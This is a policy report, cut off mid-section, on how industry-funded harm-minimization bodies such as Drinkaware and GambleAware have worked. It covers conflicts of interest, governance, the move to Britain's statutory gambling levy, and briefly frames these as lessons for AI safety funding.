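# How well industry-funded harm-minimization bodies have worked, and the lessons for AI

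## What these bodies are, why industries pay for them, and how to judge them

A harm-minimization body is an organization funded wholly or largely by an industry, with the stated purpose of reducing the harm that industry's products do. Drinkaware, a British charity funded mainly by alcohol companies, gives the public advice about drinking. GambleAware, another British charity, spent years paying for treatment and helplines with donations from gambling companies. Developers of advanced AI systems now fund, give access to, or belong to organizations that work on the safety of those systems, so the record of the older industries is relevant to AI.

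The most common job of these bodies is public education, through websites, leaflets, school lessons, and slogans on posters and bottles. Many also give grants to researchers. In gambling, some pay clinics and charities to treat people who cannot stop. Others keep a marketing code, a set of rules on advertising and packaging that companies agree to follow. The Portman Group, which Britain's leading drinks producers formed in 1989, keeps one. Some bodies also test products, though the tests can have little to do with harm. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, point out that test houses, the laboratories that check gambling products against technical standards, assess whether a game is fair and transparent but not whether it is safe.

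Alcohol companies have set up and funded so many harm-minimization bodies that these bodies have their own name, social aspects organizations.

### Where the model came from

These industry-funded bodies began in public relations. *The Origins and Purposes of Alcohol Industry Social Aspects Organizations* (McCambridge, Garry and Room, 2021) traces their history through internal papers that American lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release. From 1950 the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised Licensed Beverage Industries, an organization of American distillers. The plan was to pay for scientific research, both to improve the industry's image and to keep the public from seeing spirits as the cause of alcoholism. In December 1953 the firm began similar work for the cigarette makers, who are usually credited with inventing this approach. It set up and ran the Tobacco Industry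 Research Committee for them.

The distillers' written objectives for 1959 to 1964 included supporting research that would bring alcoholism under control and preventing "misconceptions suggesting that liquor is the cause of alcoholism". An internal evaluation in 1964 called research funding "the essential keystone of all the industry activities in this field". The programme was large for its day. Licensed Beverage Industries had made 125 grants by 1966, and its successor reported a running total of 372 by 1979.

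In the 1970s and 1980s, the alcohol industry faced a new threat from researchers who argued that alcohol did damage throughout the drinking population, not only to alcoholics. That made higher prices and fewer outlets the obvious remedies. The largest companies responded by backing national organizations that represented beer, wine and spirits producers together. Mialon and McCambridge (2018), in *Alcohol industry corporate social responsibility initiatives and harmful drinking*, date the Dutch body Stichting Verantwoorde Alcoholconsumptie to 1984 and count more than 40 social aspects organizations worldwide by 2013. The big global producers also belong to an international one, the International Alliance for Responsible Drinking.

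The papers behind this history are mostly American and reached the archive through tobacco litigation, so they show what some of the founders wanted but much less about what each of the forty-odd bodies does today. A body could still do some good even if its founders were cynical.

### The conflict of interest in numbers

The basic difficulty is that customers who consume at harmful levels are valuable to the industry. *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England* (Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues, 2018) calculated how much revenue heavy drinkers supply. It matched what 16,872 people told a national health survey about their drinking to the prices that similar people recorded in two-week spending diaries. The British guideline for low-risk drinking is 14 units a week, a unit being 8 grams of pure alcohol. The quarter of the population who drank more than that supplied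 68% of alcohol revenue. That quarter includes harmful drinkers, whom the government defines as women drinking 36 units or more a week and men drinking 51 or more. They made up 4% of the population and supplied 23% of revenue.

Bhattacharya worked at the Institute of Alcohol Studies, a research group with roots in the temperance movement, so the critics have interests too. But the data come from government surveys, which the heaviest drinkers seldom answer, so the estimated share is probably too low.

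Alcohol sales in England came to about £35 billion in 2014, and harmful drinkers accounted for 23% of that, or roughly £8 billion. If a harm-minimization body got them to cut their spending by a tenth, the industry would lose £0.8 billion a year in sales. If everyone drinking above the guideline cut their spending by a tenth, it would lose £2.4 billion. Drinkaware's budget at the time was around £5 million, so the smaller loss is about 160 times its budget and the larger one about 480 times.

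That comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. The £35 billion is what drinkers paid, so it includes tax and the takings of pubs and shops, and the companies that fund Drinkaware would bear only part of the fall. Not all of the revenue they lost would have been profit, either. Yet if the funders bore just a tenth of the smaller loss, they would still lose £80 million a year, sixteen times what they gave. A company that pays for such a body either expects it to have a small effect on heavy drinking or is getting something else for its money.

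The industry's answer is that people can drink less but better, buying fewer but more expensive drinks. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated that if everyone drinking above the guideline cut down to it, revenue would fall by 38%, or £13 billion. To make up the loss on beer in pubs, the price of a pint would have to rise by £2.64, to £6.15. That is a rise of £1.09 per unit of alcohol, compared with 24p after inflation over the whole decade to 2015. The loss of revenue would be 24% if people gave up their cheapest drinks first, and 51% if they gave up their most expensive first. Higher prices could plausibly make up for a modest decline in drinking, but not for full compliance with the advice that the industry had promised, in a 2011 agreement with the government, to help people follow.

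Gambling revenue is even more concentrated. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, obtained a year of records from about 140,000 British online accounts at seven operators and found that the industry depends heavily on a relatively small number of customers. An earlier study they review, of gamblers at the online company bwin, estimated that 7% of fixed-odds sports bettors supplied 80% of the net revenue from that betting, and 4.9% of casino players supplied 80% of the net revenue from casino games. These estimates are rough because the study does not make clear how it treated customers who won more than they lost.

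It is harder to tell how much of that money comes from people who are being harmed. Account records show exactly what someone lost but not whether they could afford it. Surveys can ask about harm, but gamblers remember their spending poorly. In an Australian test that Forrest and McHale describe, only 4.1% of 514 online bettors came within 10% of their true result for the previous thirty days. Published estimates therefore vary widely. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed several, including a Finnish survey in which people with gambling problems were 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of spending, and a study of account data that put the share for online casino games above 70%. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Gambling* (2024) gives around 60% for people gambling at harmful levels. Two campaign groups publicize figures in between.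 The Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Gambling industry makes almost half its revenue from just 12%* (2024) concerns the most harmed gamblers in Australia, and Stop Predatory Gambling's *The demographic sources of Ontario gambling revenue* gives 35% for all gambling in that province and 60% for machines.

Kesaite and colleagues warn against comparing such numbers directly, since the studies define both harm and spending differently. Heavy spending and harm also overlap only partly. Of the Finns who spent the most, 29% had a gambling problem. Still, even the lowest estimate amounts to a lot of money. British customers lose £6.4 billion a year gambling online. If the Finnish share held there, a 10% fall in spending by people with gambling problems would cost operators about £120 million a year. If the World Health Organization's share held, it would cost them about £380 million.

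### Why companies say they pay, and why critics think they do

Companies do offer reasons, and some of them are decent. Baggott (2006), in *Alcohol strategy and the drinks industry*, interviewed 25 people in and around British alcohol policy, 14 of them from the industry. The industry accepted that making and selling alcohol carries social responsibilities. It also openly acknowledged that large producers wanted to protect their brands, especially after bad press about binge drinking. Another reason is expertise, since producers know how people drink and how to sell to them, and publicans know which customers cause trouble.

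Companies also have reach, because they control product labels, bars and shop tills. Under *Challenge 25*, for instance, shops ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations* reproduces a submission in which the Association of Convenience Stores credits such schemes with a significant drop in underage purchases. The association has an interest in crediting its members, but the mechanism is sensible, and no health charity could put a trained cashier in every corner shop. Baggott, who sat on the advisory council of the Institute of Alcohol Studies and was not sympathetic to the industry, thought it would be short-sighted to exclude companies on principle.

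Critics think companies fund these bodies to protect their business interests. Yoon and Lam (2013), in *The illusion of righteousness*, studied the social responsibility work of the three largest alcohol producers and an international body they supported. They concluded that this work presented alcohol problems as a matter of personal responsibility, promoted voluntary rules to prevent or delay binding ones, and served as indirect marketing.

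Critics who say these bodies shift blame onto drinkers can quote the industry itself. Samuel Chilcote, who ran the American distillers' council before moving to the tobacco industry's lobby, recalled that the distillers wanted the public to see alcohol abuse as "a people problem and not a product problem". The council's 1981 guidelines for public service advertising asked for the same message. The message has commercial value because it directs policy towards the minority who misuse alcohol and away from price and availability, which affect everybody's drinking. British trade bodies were still making this case decades later. In a consultation response, the Wine and Spirit Trade Association opposed a higher minimum price for alcohol because it would affect all drinkers, however responsibly they drank.

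The alcohol industry's advertising is hard to reconcile with its talk of responsibility. *Recruiting the “Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow”*, an analysis of advertisers' own case studies, quotes one from 2004 for the beer Miller Lite: "we had to attract these young heavy drinkers". The industry was also paying for moderation campaigns at the time.

A brewer that donates to one of these bodies can sincerely want fewer drunk drivers while also enjoying the good publicity and hoping to avoid a tax rise. Motives are hard to establish, and knowing them wouldn't show whether the donation did any good, so it makes more sense to judge the bodies by how they behave and what they achieve.

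### Three questions to ask of any such body

*Is it captured?* A body is captured when its choices serve its funders' interests where these conflict with its stated purpose. A campaign against drink-driving is therefore little evidence either way, since it costs a brewer almost nothing and the public gains from it. Choices that put the funders' money at stake are better evidence, such as what the body tells a government about price, or whether it funds research into the products that do the most damage. Capture doesn't require corrupt staff, because a body can serve its funders by never addressing tax.

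*Credibility* is how far the people who must rely on a body believe it, whether or not it deserves belief. It varies with the audience. One of Baggott's industry interviewees said that the Portman Group could be "tough on its paymasters", but people outside the industry described it to him as a powerful public relations body and lobbyist. Credibility makes a body captured by its funders more dangerous, but without it an honest body's work can be wasted, because doctors will not hand out its leaflets.

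The most important question is whether harm falls, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle it. A captured body may still pay for a clinic that saves lives, and an independent one may run a widely trusted campaign that doesn't change what people do. But capture limits the kinds of harm a body will try to reduce. Wardle and colleagues argue that self-regulation works best where public and private interests are closely aligned, and that gambling harm is a poor candidate because effective control would cut profits.

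### Why counting activity is not enough

Harm-minimization bodies mostly report activity measures, which count what they did, such as leaflets printed, calls answered and bar staff trained. Harm measures count injuries, deaths, debts or other damage. Babor, Robaina and Brown (2018), in *Is the alcohol industry doing well by ‘doing good’*, examined a 2012 compendium of 3,551 industry actions to reduce harmful drinking. That count doesn't show whether anyone drank less. A leaflet prevents a case of liver disease only if someone reads it, believes it, drinks less because of it and keeps that up for years.

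Gambling is a useful example because operators can track what their customers do. Many websites let players limit how much they can deposit or spend. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which heavy players who set a limit cut their spending by more than those who did not. But only 1.31% of the gamblers, about 650 people, set a limit, and they may well have already decided to cut down. In a separate experiment, researchers sent some online gamblers messages that prompted them to set a limit and compared them with a control group. The messages made people more inclined to set limits, but their gambling did not fall. An operator that reported only the number of limits set would have made the messages look effective.

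Measures of harm also have problems. The usual one in Britain is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions and gives a score from 0 to 27, with 8 or more counting as problem gambling. The index leaves out family conflict, relationship breakdown, violence and suicide attempts, so the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, asks about them separately. SBC News (2026), a trade outlet, reported that the share of adults scoring 8 or more fell from 2.7% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025. But the moderate-risk group just below them grew from 3.1% to 3.5%, so the two groups together went from 5.8% to 5.9%. People can therefore claim or deny progress by choosing which figure to quote.

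Even if the fall in problem gambling is real, its cause still has to be shown. The government capped stakes on online slot games in the spring of 2025, and people's incomes and habits change from year to year. To credit a harm-minimization body, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They can use a control group to approximate this for a single programme, but not for a whole organization, where the estimate also has to account for any law that might have passed instead.

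A body's net benefit is B − p × L, where B is the harm its programmes prevent, L is the harm a law would prevent, and p is how much the body's existence lowers the chance of that law passing. In an invented example, the programmes cut alcohol deaths by 1%, a tax rise would cut them by 10%, and the body makes the tax rise 20 percentage points less likely. The net benefit is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, so deaths are on average 1% higher than they would have been without the body, even though every evaluation of an individual programme is positive. If the law had no chance of passing anyway, p is zero and even a weak programme is a gain. A body could also make a law more likely, for instance by paying for research that embarrasses its funders, in which case p is negative and the net benefit is greater than B.

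In at least one case, p looks large. In 1979 the United States was considering compulsory health warnings on alcohol containers. According to an account that McCambridge and colleagues found in Hill and Knowlton's papers, an alliance across the drinks trade blocked the proposal. When attention turned to the damage that drinking in pregnancy does to the fetus, the firm proposed a new organization, the Beverage Alcohol Information Council, as the private sector's response. Ten trade associations joined. The council ran a national education campaign on drinking and pregnancy, which was a success on any measure of activity, and it dissuaded the government from going ahead with the regulation. Congress did not pass a warning-label law until 1988.

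Hill and Knowlton sold such victories and had every reason to exaggerate its part in this one. It is also unclear how much drinking the labels would have prevented; if very little, then L was small and the delay harmed few people's health. But the fair comparison for the campaign is a country with a warning on every bottle perhaps nine years sooner, rather than one with no information about drinking and pregnancy.

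## Who pays: voluntary donations and compulsory levies in gambling

From 2002 to 2025, gambling companies in Britain gave what they chose towards research, prevention and treatment, much of it to the charity that became GambleAware. In April 2025 a statutory levy replaced these donations. The law now sets the amount, and public bodies decide where it goes. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026.

### From an industry trust to an independent board

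GambleAware began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. Companies donated when they chose to. In a history published as it closed, GambleAware writes that the Gambling Act 2005 reinforced this approach by not setting out any other way to raise money. That is hard to reconcile with section 123 of the same Act, which gave ministers the power to impose a levy, though they did not use it until twenty years later.

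The industry had a reason to keep donations voluntary. After a review by the Gambling Commission in 2008, three bodies divided up the work, and the trade magazine InterGame described the arrangement as an alternative to a statutory levy. The original charity, renamed the GREaT Foundation, raised money from companies. A new charity, the Responsible Gambling Fund, decided who received it, and a strategy board advised the regulator on priorities. The design was sensible in principle because it separated fundraising from spending. The sums were small. The Charity Commission's page *The Responsible Gambling Fund* lists an income of £5.1 million for the year to March 2011.

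The design lasted about two years. In July 2011 the Responsible Gambling Fund pulled out, saying it was "unable to operate with a degree of independence", according to Civil Society's *'Unworkable' funding partnership between gambling charities shut down* (2011). The GREaT Foundation then took over the Fund's talks with GamCare, the charity that runs the National Gambling Helpline, so the fundraisers were now also negotiating a grant. In December, Civil Society's *Gambling charities solve dispute by merging* (2011) reported that the Fund and the Foundation would merge. Britain's biggest gambling groups launched the merged body, the Responsible Gambling Trust, at a London casino in 2012. By November of that year, half of its trustees had links to the industry.

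GambleAware's history covers this episode in one sentence, saying that government and "stakeholders" concluded that the model was not working. It leaves out the distributing body's complaint about independence, which makes the remedy look more reasonable than it was. Trustees had resigned because they could not act independently, and the remedy put fundraising and spending back under one board, half of it linked to the donors. The split probably failed because it separated the two charities without separating either from the donors. A distributor that annoyed the companies could still expect to receive less money to distribute.

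Later reforms made the trust much more independent of the industry. In 2016 it took the name GambleAware and appointed an independent chair. In June 2018 the trustees decided to stop appointing people who worked in gambling, and by the end of that year the board had no industry members. Later trustees included NHS managers, a government lawyer and a former appeal judge. The charity published its donations every quarter, invited officials to observe its board meetings and wrote rules for its staff's dealings with donors. From 2022 a council of people who had experienced gambling harm advised it. Operators had no say in how the charity spent their donations, but they still decided how much to give.

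### What voluntary payment did to the budget

Gambling companies had to contribute something each year to work on gambling harm as a condition of their licences, but they could choose the amount. In 2020 the regulator, the Gambling Commission, asked its expert advisers, the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, about the case for a levy. The board's paper, which the Commission published, put the share of licensed operators contributing in 2018/19 at 64%. In 2019/20 GambleAware received more than 600 donations, but ten companies supplied 63% of the money, so the charity could not easily have risked offending those ten.

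Voluntary donations barely grew for a long time. The industry met a target of £5 million in the year before the 2012 merger, and LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the old system, puts the 2013 total at about £6 million. The total had risen by 2022, but Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Harm (Social and Economic Impact of the Gambling Industry Committee Report)* (2022) records a peer's comparison of the voluntary levy for gambling harm, which raised £20 million a year or less, with a compulsory levy for the benefit of horseracing, which raised about £80 million, at least four times as much.

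By then, operators had begun to promise larger sums. In June 2020 the five biggest committed £100 million to GambleAware over four years, in instalments rising each year. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling (2020) reviewed the industry's funding announcements and noted that no new money had yet appeared, that nobody was sure when it would, and that the announcements did not mention prevention.

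GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025 records donations of £27.4 million, down from £84.5 million the year before. Both figures include regulatory settlements, which are payments that companies offer when they settle a case with the Gambling Commission. Without settlements, donations fell 52%, from £51.0 million to £24.3 million. The table sets these figures beside the first year of the levy. The last column divides each sum by £17.5 billion, the Gambling Commission's figure for the British gambling market in the year to March 2026. Revenue was probably a little lower in the two earlier years, so the true shares for those years would be slightly higher.

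| Year to March | Ordinary donations to GambleAware | Regulatory settlements | Statutory levy | Donations or levy as a share of £17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £51.0m | £33.5m | none | 0.29% |
| 2025 | £24.3m | £3.1m | none | 0.14% |
| 2026 | GambleAware stopped accepting them | not given here | just under £120m | about 0.7% |

The settlements made up 40% of GambleAware's donations in the year to March 2024, so the charity had more money when more companies had been in trouble with the regulator. The money was supposed to speed up new work rather than replace ordinary funding. But in April 2024, with ordinary funding shrinking, the Gambling Commission agreed that GambleAware could use it to keep existing services open.

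GambleAware said ordinary donations fell because the four leading operators paid less. The operators probably cut their donations because their four-year pledge had ended and they could expect a compulsory bill soon, as the government had begun consulting on a levy in October 2023. GambleAware had listed among its main risks that donations might shrink or stop before the levy began, which could force it to cut services or even close.

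The people using GambleAware's services were largely shielded from the drop in income, because the charity cut its spending only from £52.5 million to £49.1 million and covered the gap from reserves. It ran a deficit of £19.4 million, after a surplus of £34 million the year before, and could do so because it had £64 million in reserve. But a charity that has to keep more than a year's spending in reserve in case its donors change their minds cannot spend that money on treatment, and few of the small charities that depended on GambleAware could have done the same.

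### The case against GambleAware, and its defence

Critics complained that GambleAware depended on gambling companies, was cautious about what it funded, and described gambling harm in ways that suited those companies.

Dependence on industry donations hurt GambleAware's credibility even where nobody had shown that it affected a decision. The Advisory Board wrote in 2020 that negative perceptions of the voluntary system were "deeply ingrained, persistent" and damaged public confidence. In February 2022 GambleAware lost its most valuable partner when NHS England wrote that it would stop jointly funding specialist gambling clinics with the charity. GambleAware complains that the letter came without prior discussion and attributes it to criticism of the voluntary system.

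The argument grew heated in the last year of donations. In April 2025 a committee of MPs heard from critics including Heather Wardle, the academic who led the Lancet commission on gambling. According to SBC News (2025), GambleAware's chief executive accused the committee of making "unsubstantiated claims", and organizations that had received industry money wrote a letter calling the idea of a harmful influence "absolute fantasy". These organizations had provided services for years when the state paid for little or nothing, and they had a right to be annoyed. But they also depended on the industry's money, so their assurance that it was harmless is weak evidence.

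The Charity Commission's view counts for more. In 2024 the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organization, complained to the Commission about GambleAware's funding. The Commission reviewed the complaint and the charity's reply, and closed the case without criticism or findings. GambleAware quotes the regulator as being satisfied that reliance on industry money "does not impact on decision-making about its activities". This clearly answers the claim that donors were giving orders, but is a weaker answer to the worry that a charity which needs its donors may learn to avoid subjects they dislike without being asked. A regulator can check policies and minutes for interference, but finding that kind of avoidance requires looking at what the charity chose to fund and say.

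In the year to March 2025, 77% of GambleAware's charitable spending went on treatment, 15% on education and prevention, and 8% on research. This split is suggestive but fairly weak evidence of capture by the industry. Research might lead to restrictions on gambling products, while treatment begins after the companies have taken the money. But the network of services GambleAware funded treated 11,960 people that year and was the country's main source of such help, so even an entirely independent funder might have hesitated to turn some of them away to pay for more studies.

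The complaint about framing is stronger, at least for the early years. The LabourList contributor argues that bookmakers resisting reform promoted the ideas of "responsible" and "safer" gambling, largely through organizations willing to take their money, and that these ideas direct attention to the gambler and away from addictive products. GambleAware itself was called the Responsible Gambling Trust until 2016. The bookmakers also had their own body for public messages, the Senet Group, known for the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". GambleAware partly concedes the point in its own history, where it says it learned from Bet Regret, an early campaign, to present harm as the outcome of heavy marketing and a culture that treats betting as normal.

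In its later years, GambleAware called for changes that would have cost its donors money. It wanted tighter rules on gambling advertising and sponsorship, and in May 2024 it recommended replacing the industry's "Take Time To Think" message with proper health warnings. It also commissioned a comparison of Britain with six other countries, which found that Britain had the most evidence of harm from gambling marketing and the fewest restrictions on it. A body captured by the industry would have had little reason to pay for such research. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records a peer putting the finding to the gambling minister in June 2026.

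GambleAware's supporters emphasize its call for a statutory levy, which it says it first made in 2017. The charity argued for a system that could close it, and it has since closed, which strongly suggests that the people running it were sincere. It is less clear that they were defying their biggest donors. The *UK Gambling Act Review* by Vixio, a firm that analyses gambling regulation, reports that under the voluntary system companies typically gave 0.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings, while the largest operators had separately arranged to put 1% towards preventing harm. The levy's top rate is 1.1%, so it cost a company that was keeping to the 1% arrangement little extra and made its smaller rivals pay too.

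The governance reforms of 2016 to 2018 seem to have made a real difference. The trust set up in 2012 replaced a more independent arrangement that had collapsed, and half its board had links to the donors, so critics were right to distrust it. The reformed charity asked for advertising restrictions, but it had the same donors and never persuaded enough of the people whose cooperation it needed that it had changed.

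### How the levy works

The levy took effect on 6 April 2025. According to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025), rates run from 0.1% to 1.1% depending on the kind of gambling, and for most operators they apply to revenue from customers in Great Britain. The Commission invoices operators on 1 September, and they must pay in full before 1 October or risk losing their licences. Donations to charity do not reduce the bill, so an operator cannot replace the levy with a gift to an organization it prefers.

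A company with £100 million of revenue owes £1.1 million at the top rate of the levy. It would have given £100,000 at the previously customary rate of 0.1%, and could have given less without losing its licence. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, the minister Murray (2025) told Parliament. Murray later said that about 83% came from online and other remote operators.

The law also allocates half of the money to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. In England, NHS England is in charge of treatment, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (a unit of the health department) of prevention, and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, of research. A levy of £120 million provides roughly £60 million for treatment, £36 million for prevention and £24 million for research across Britain. In its last full year, GambleAware spent £37.7 million,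 £7.4 million and £3.8 million on these respectively. Research had the largest proportional increase, to about six times as much money. The categories do not match exactly, and GambleAware was not the only body spending industry money, but these differences are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

No company can now threaten to give less because it dislikes a study. But the budget still depends on gambling revenue, so if a prevention programme cut that revenue by a tenth, the levy would eventually shrink by about a tenth too. Some of the money also still comes from people with gambling problems. GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research* notes that some researchers refuse any money derived from gambling revenue for this reason, and a levy does not meet that objection. GREO also notes that working with companies can give researchers access to data and premises that they might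 not otherwise get unless a regulator requires it. Researchers could lose that access under a levy, which by itself only obliges companies to pay.

A different conflict of interest has appeared in government. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for the levy and is also the ministry for the gambling industry. According to SBC News' *DCMS updates governance remit of new UK gambling levy* (2025), the department's director for sport and gambling chairs the board that oversees the system, whose ten members sit on it because of the posts they hold. Baroness Twycross, the gambling minister, told the Lords committee in June 2026 that she would like the licensed industry to grow while harm falls. Ministers who want an industry to grow are not impartial judges of how much harm it does. A campaigner writing for LabourList accuses the department of caring more about the health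 of gambling companies than of their customers, although the bodies that award the grants are concerned with health and research rather than with the industry.

### A difficult handover

Anna Hargrave, GambleAware's last chief executive, wrote to Parliament's culture committee on 30 March 2026, the day before the charity closed. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarizes and quotes it. She warned that nobody would lead the new system when it started on 1 April and that no national strategy had been published. She said that not all the new funding bodies had accepted GambleAware's offers of help, and some had asked too late. The charity had spent £8.3 million over its final year to keep the system stable while those bodies made their decisions.

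Hargrave's most serious warning was that if regional and national services keep patient records in different systems, staff could miss signs that someone needs urgent help. Many of these patients are at risk of suicide. GambleAware had wanted every treatment provider to report through one clinical system, but NHS England turned the idea down. Hargrave also reported that a self-help app with more than 10,000 users had closed, and that the long-term future of the charity's website and campaigns was uncertain.

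Hargrave was describing the replacement of her own organization, so she was hardly neutral, but the government's actions support her account of the funding gap. Days before the changeover, Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reported that the department had created an emergency fund because slow decisions about where to send the levy money threatened to leave some charities without funding. The fund offered three months of grants to organizations that had relied on voluntary funding and had failed to win any from the levy. By then, the levy had been collecting money for most of a year.

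The levy has made total funding predictable, but so far it has not done the same for GamCare, the largest treatment charity, which came through the transition in decent shape. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that its reserves rose from £11 million to almost £16 million, which the charity linked to uncertainty about future funding. Its average number of staff fell from 253 to 229. NHS England gave it treatment contracts for only one year, which is not obviously better for planning a clinic than a donor's four-year promise. The government also plans to abolish NHS England and pass its role to local health boards from April 2027.

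The choice of who gets the money has also caused trouble. The recipients of the first prevention grants in England, worth £25.4 million, included several charities that had taken industry money, among them GamCare and YGAM, which teaches young people about gambling (SBC News, 2026). LabourList's contributor complained that officials had refused newer, independent charities on vague grounds while approving older ones whose reserves came from years of industry funding. Any switch from donations to public money has this weakness, because an organization that has had rich backers for twenty years has the accounts, staff and track record that a government grants office looks for.

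Tupikova (2026) reported in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* that officials added seven organizations to the list in November 2026, bringing the total to 40. One was Chapter One, a project of Gambling with Lives, the charity founded by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide. The addition partly answers the complaint, though it came seven months after the first grants began.

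Nobody can yet say whether the levy has reduced harm. Most of the services it pays for started only in April 2026.

### Other ways of paying

North American bodies mix industry and public money in different proportions. Ontario's Responsible Gambling Council has received provincial funding and fees from RG Check, its accreditation program for casinos and gambling websites. Ontario has required operators in its online market to obtain this accreditation. This requirement gives the council a steadier income than donations would, but the council still earns fees from the businesses it assesses.

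The National Council on Problem Gambling, founded in 1972, is the main American charity in the field. It takes no position for or against legal gambling, and its members and donors include gambling companies. In 2021 the National Football League, which had begun to earn money from betting sponsorship, promised the council $6.2 million over three years. Such a grant can transform a small charity, but the donor decides when it ends.

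The Responsible Online Gaming Association is closer to the trust that British companies set up in 2002. Seven of the largest American online operators founded it in March 2024 and promised more than $20 million. They both fund it and belong to it, so it has none of the independence from its funders that GambleAware spent years building. A separate industry-backed body, the International Center for Responsible Gaming, funds research in the United States.

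Australian states made payment compulsory much earlier than Britain did. The NSW Government's *Fight against gambling harm boosted with appointment of new Trustees* dates the Responsible Gambling Fund in New South Wales to 1995, when a levy on casinos paid for it. Its trustees advise the gambling minister on how to spend the money, and the minister approves their appointment. Neighbouring Victoria gave its minister less control over the money. In 2012 it created the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation by law, with its own board and funding from taxes on gaming machines. Pubs and casinos could not cut the foundation's budget, but the state government could, and in mid-2024 it closed the foundation and divided the work among its own departments and the gambling regulator.

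## Who governs the alcohol bodies, and what they do to policy

British alcohol companies pay no levy like the one now imposed on gambling, so the bodies they fund still depend on donations. Most arguments about these bodies have been over who sits on their boards. Drinkaware began with equal numbers of industry and health trustees, and a long independent review found no evidence that the industry side had undue influence. But the companies could still shape the charity's work without winning board votes.

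### How an equal board worked at Drinkaware

Drinkaware started in 2004 as a website run by the Portman Group, the producers' body that also maintains the industry's marketing code. *Be aware of Drinkaware* (McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues, 2013) traces Drinkaware's change into a charity to a memorandum that the Portman Group agreed in 2006 with the British health and interior ministries and with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The memorandum was not legally binding. Under it, the Portman Group handed its website and education budget to a new charity, which opened at the start of 2007. Five of the thirteen board seats were for people from the industry, five for people with a health or other professional interest in alcohol, and three, including the chair's, for people from neither group.

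The communications agency 23red carried out the most thorough review of the charity, which Drinkaware (2013) published. The reviewers went through about 900 documents, surveyed 118 people who dealt with the charity and interviewed 36. By then the board had four industry trustees, four from health, two lay trustees and a lay chair. Most trustees said they worked well together, but two of the health trustees disagreed. One thought the industry trustees formed an effective lobby group, and both felt that having industry trustees led the board to avoid subjects such as pricing. The reviewers found no specific evidence of undue influence.

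McCambridge and colleagues distrust the review because 23red had worked with the alcohol industry, and because the five people overseeing the review included Jeremy Beadles of Heineken, who had led a trade association's campaign against minimum pricing in Scotland. But the panel also included Ian Gilmore, a physician who chaired the Alcohol Health Alliance, a coalition that wanted the industry off Drinkaware's board. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers looked for signs of pressure in minutes and interviews, and the minutes would not show subjects that nobody raised.

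Drinkaware's remit covered information and education, but not government policy on tax, price and licensing. This ruled out campaigning for higher alcohol prices, so industry trustees never had to vote such a campaign down. Some trustees wanted the board to agree a position on minimum pricing, but the reviewers thought this might count as lobbying.

Drinkaware's remit left it freer to support policies the industry liked. In written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2009–10, it argued that education could change Britain's drinking culture with enough investment over a long enough period. Its website said that a minimum price would make happy hours "slightly less cheerful" and, according to McCambridge and colleagues, did not acknowledge any evidence for the policy. In 2012 the charity told MPs that its rules barred it from talking about policy. A charity that can ask for more education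 but not for higher prices is not neutral between the two policies, even if its trustees act properly.

The companies' other source of control was the renewal of their funding. Their funding agreement ran out in December 2013, the year of the review. One funder told the reviewers that having four industry trustees was "not sacrosanct", but that having none would make companies less willing to pay. An industry trustee warned that donors who heard constant criticism from doctors would eventually stop giving. An addendum to the memorandum also allowed for an immediate review of the funding formula if any of the four UK governments imposed a compulsory social responsibility levy on the industry. Companies could reasonably want to avoid paying twice, but the clause gave Drinkaware a financial reason to be wary of a levy.

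The companies were also involved in the charity's administration. The legal director of Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain that sells a lot of alcohol, chaired the finance committee, and the last two finance managers had been on loan from Sainsbury's. The reviewers found no impropriety and thought these managers were better than anyone the charity could have hired at the salary it offered. They still recommended appointing a permanent finance manager because of how the arrangement looked.

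Drinkaware was planning a board of four industry, four health and four lay trustees, plus a chair. The reviewers thought this would not satisfy the charity's critics and preferred three industry, three health and six lay trustees. They also urged the charity to consider a blind trust, in which a separate body would collect the companies' money and pass it on to trustees who had no part in raising it. British advertising regulation was already funded this way. One body collected a levy on advertising spending, and another used the money to rule on complaints.

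Drinkaware overhauled its board, with a new chair and new trustees, as Civil Society's *drinkaware changes board after criticisms over links to alcohol industry* reported. Some later accounts say the industry left the board altogether. If so, it had returned by 2025, when Drinkaware announced three new trustees after an open recruitment process, including Chris Jowsey, the chief executive of a pub company. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE DRINKAWARE TRUST* lists seven trustees, so the industry has a much smaller share of the seats than in 2007.

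The funding has changed less. Drinkaware's *Governance, funding and support* describes voluntary donations from producers, pub operators, restaurants, supermarkets and other retailers. The donations are unrestricted, so a company cannot earmark its gift for a particular campaign, but it can decide not to give the next year. Drinkaware's income grew from £2.9 million in 2007 to £5.4 million in 2011, when the board was discussing a target of £15 million by 2015. Open Charities' *THE DRINKAWARE TRUST* puts income in 2024 at £6.3 million, which is less than in 2011 after inflation.

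### DrinkWise and the International Alliance

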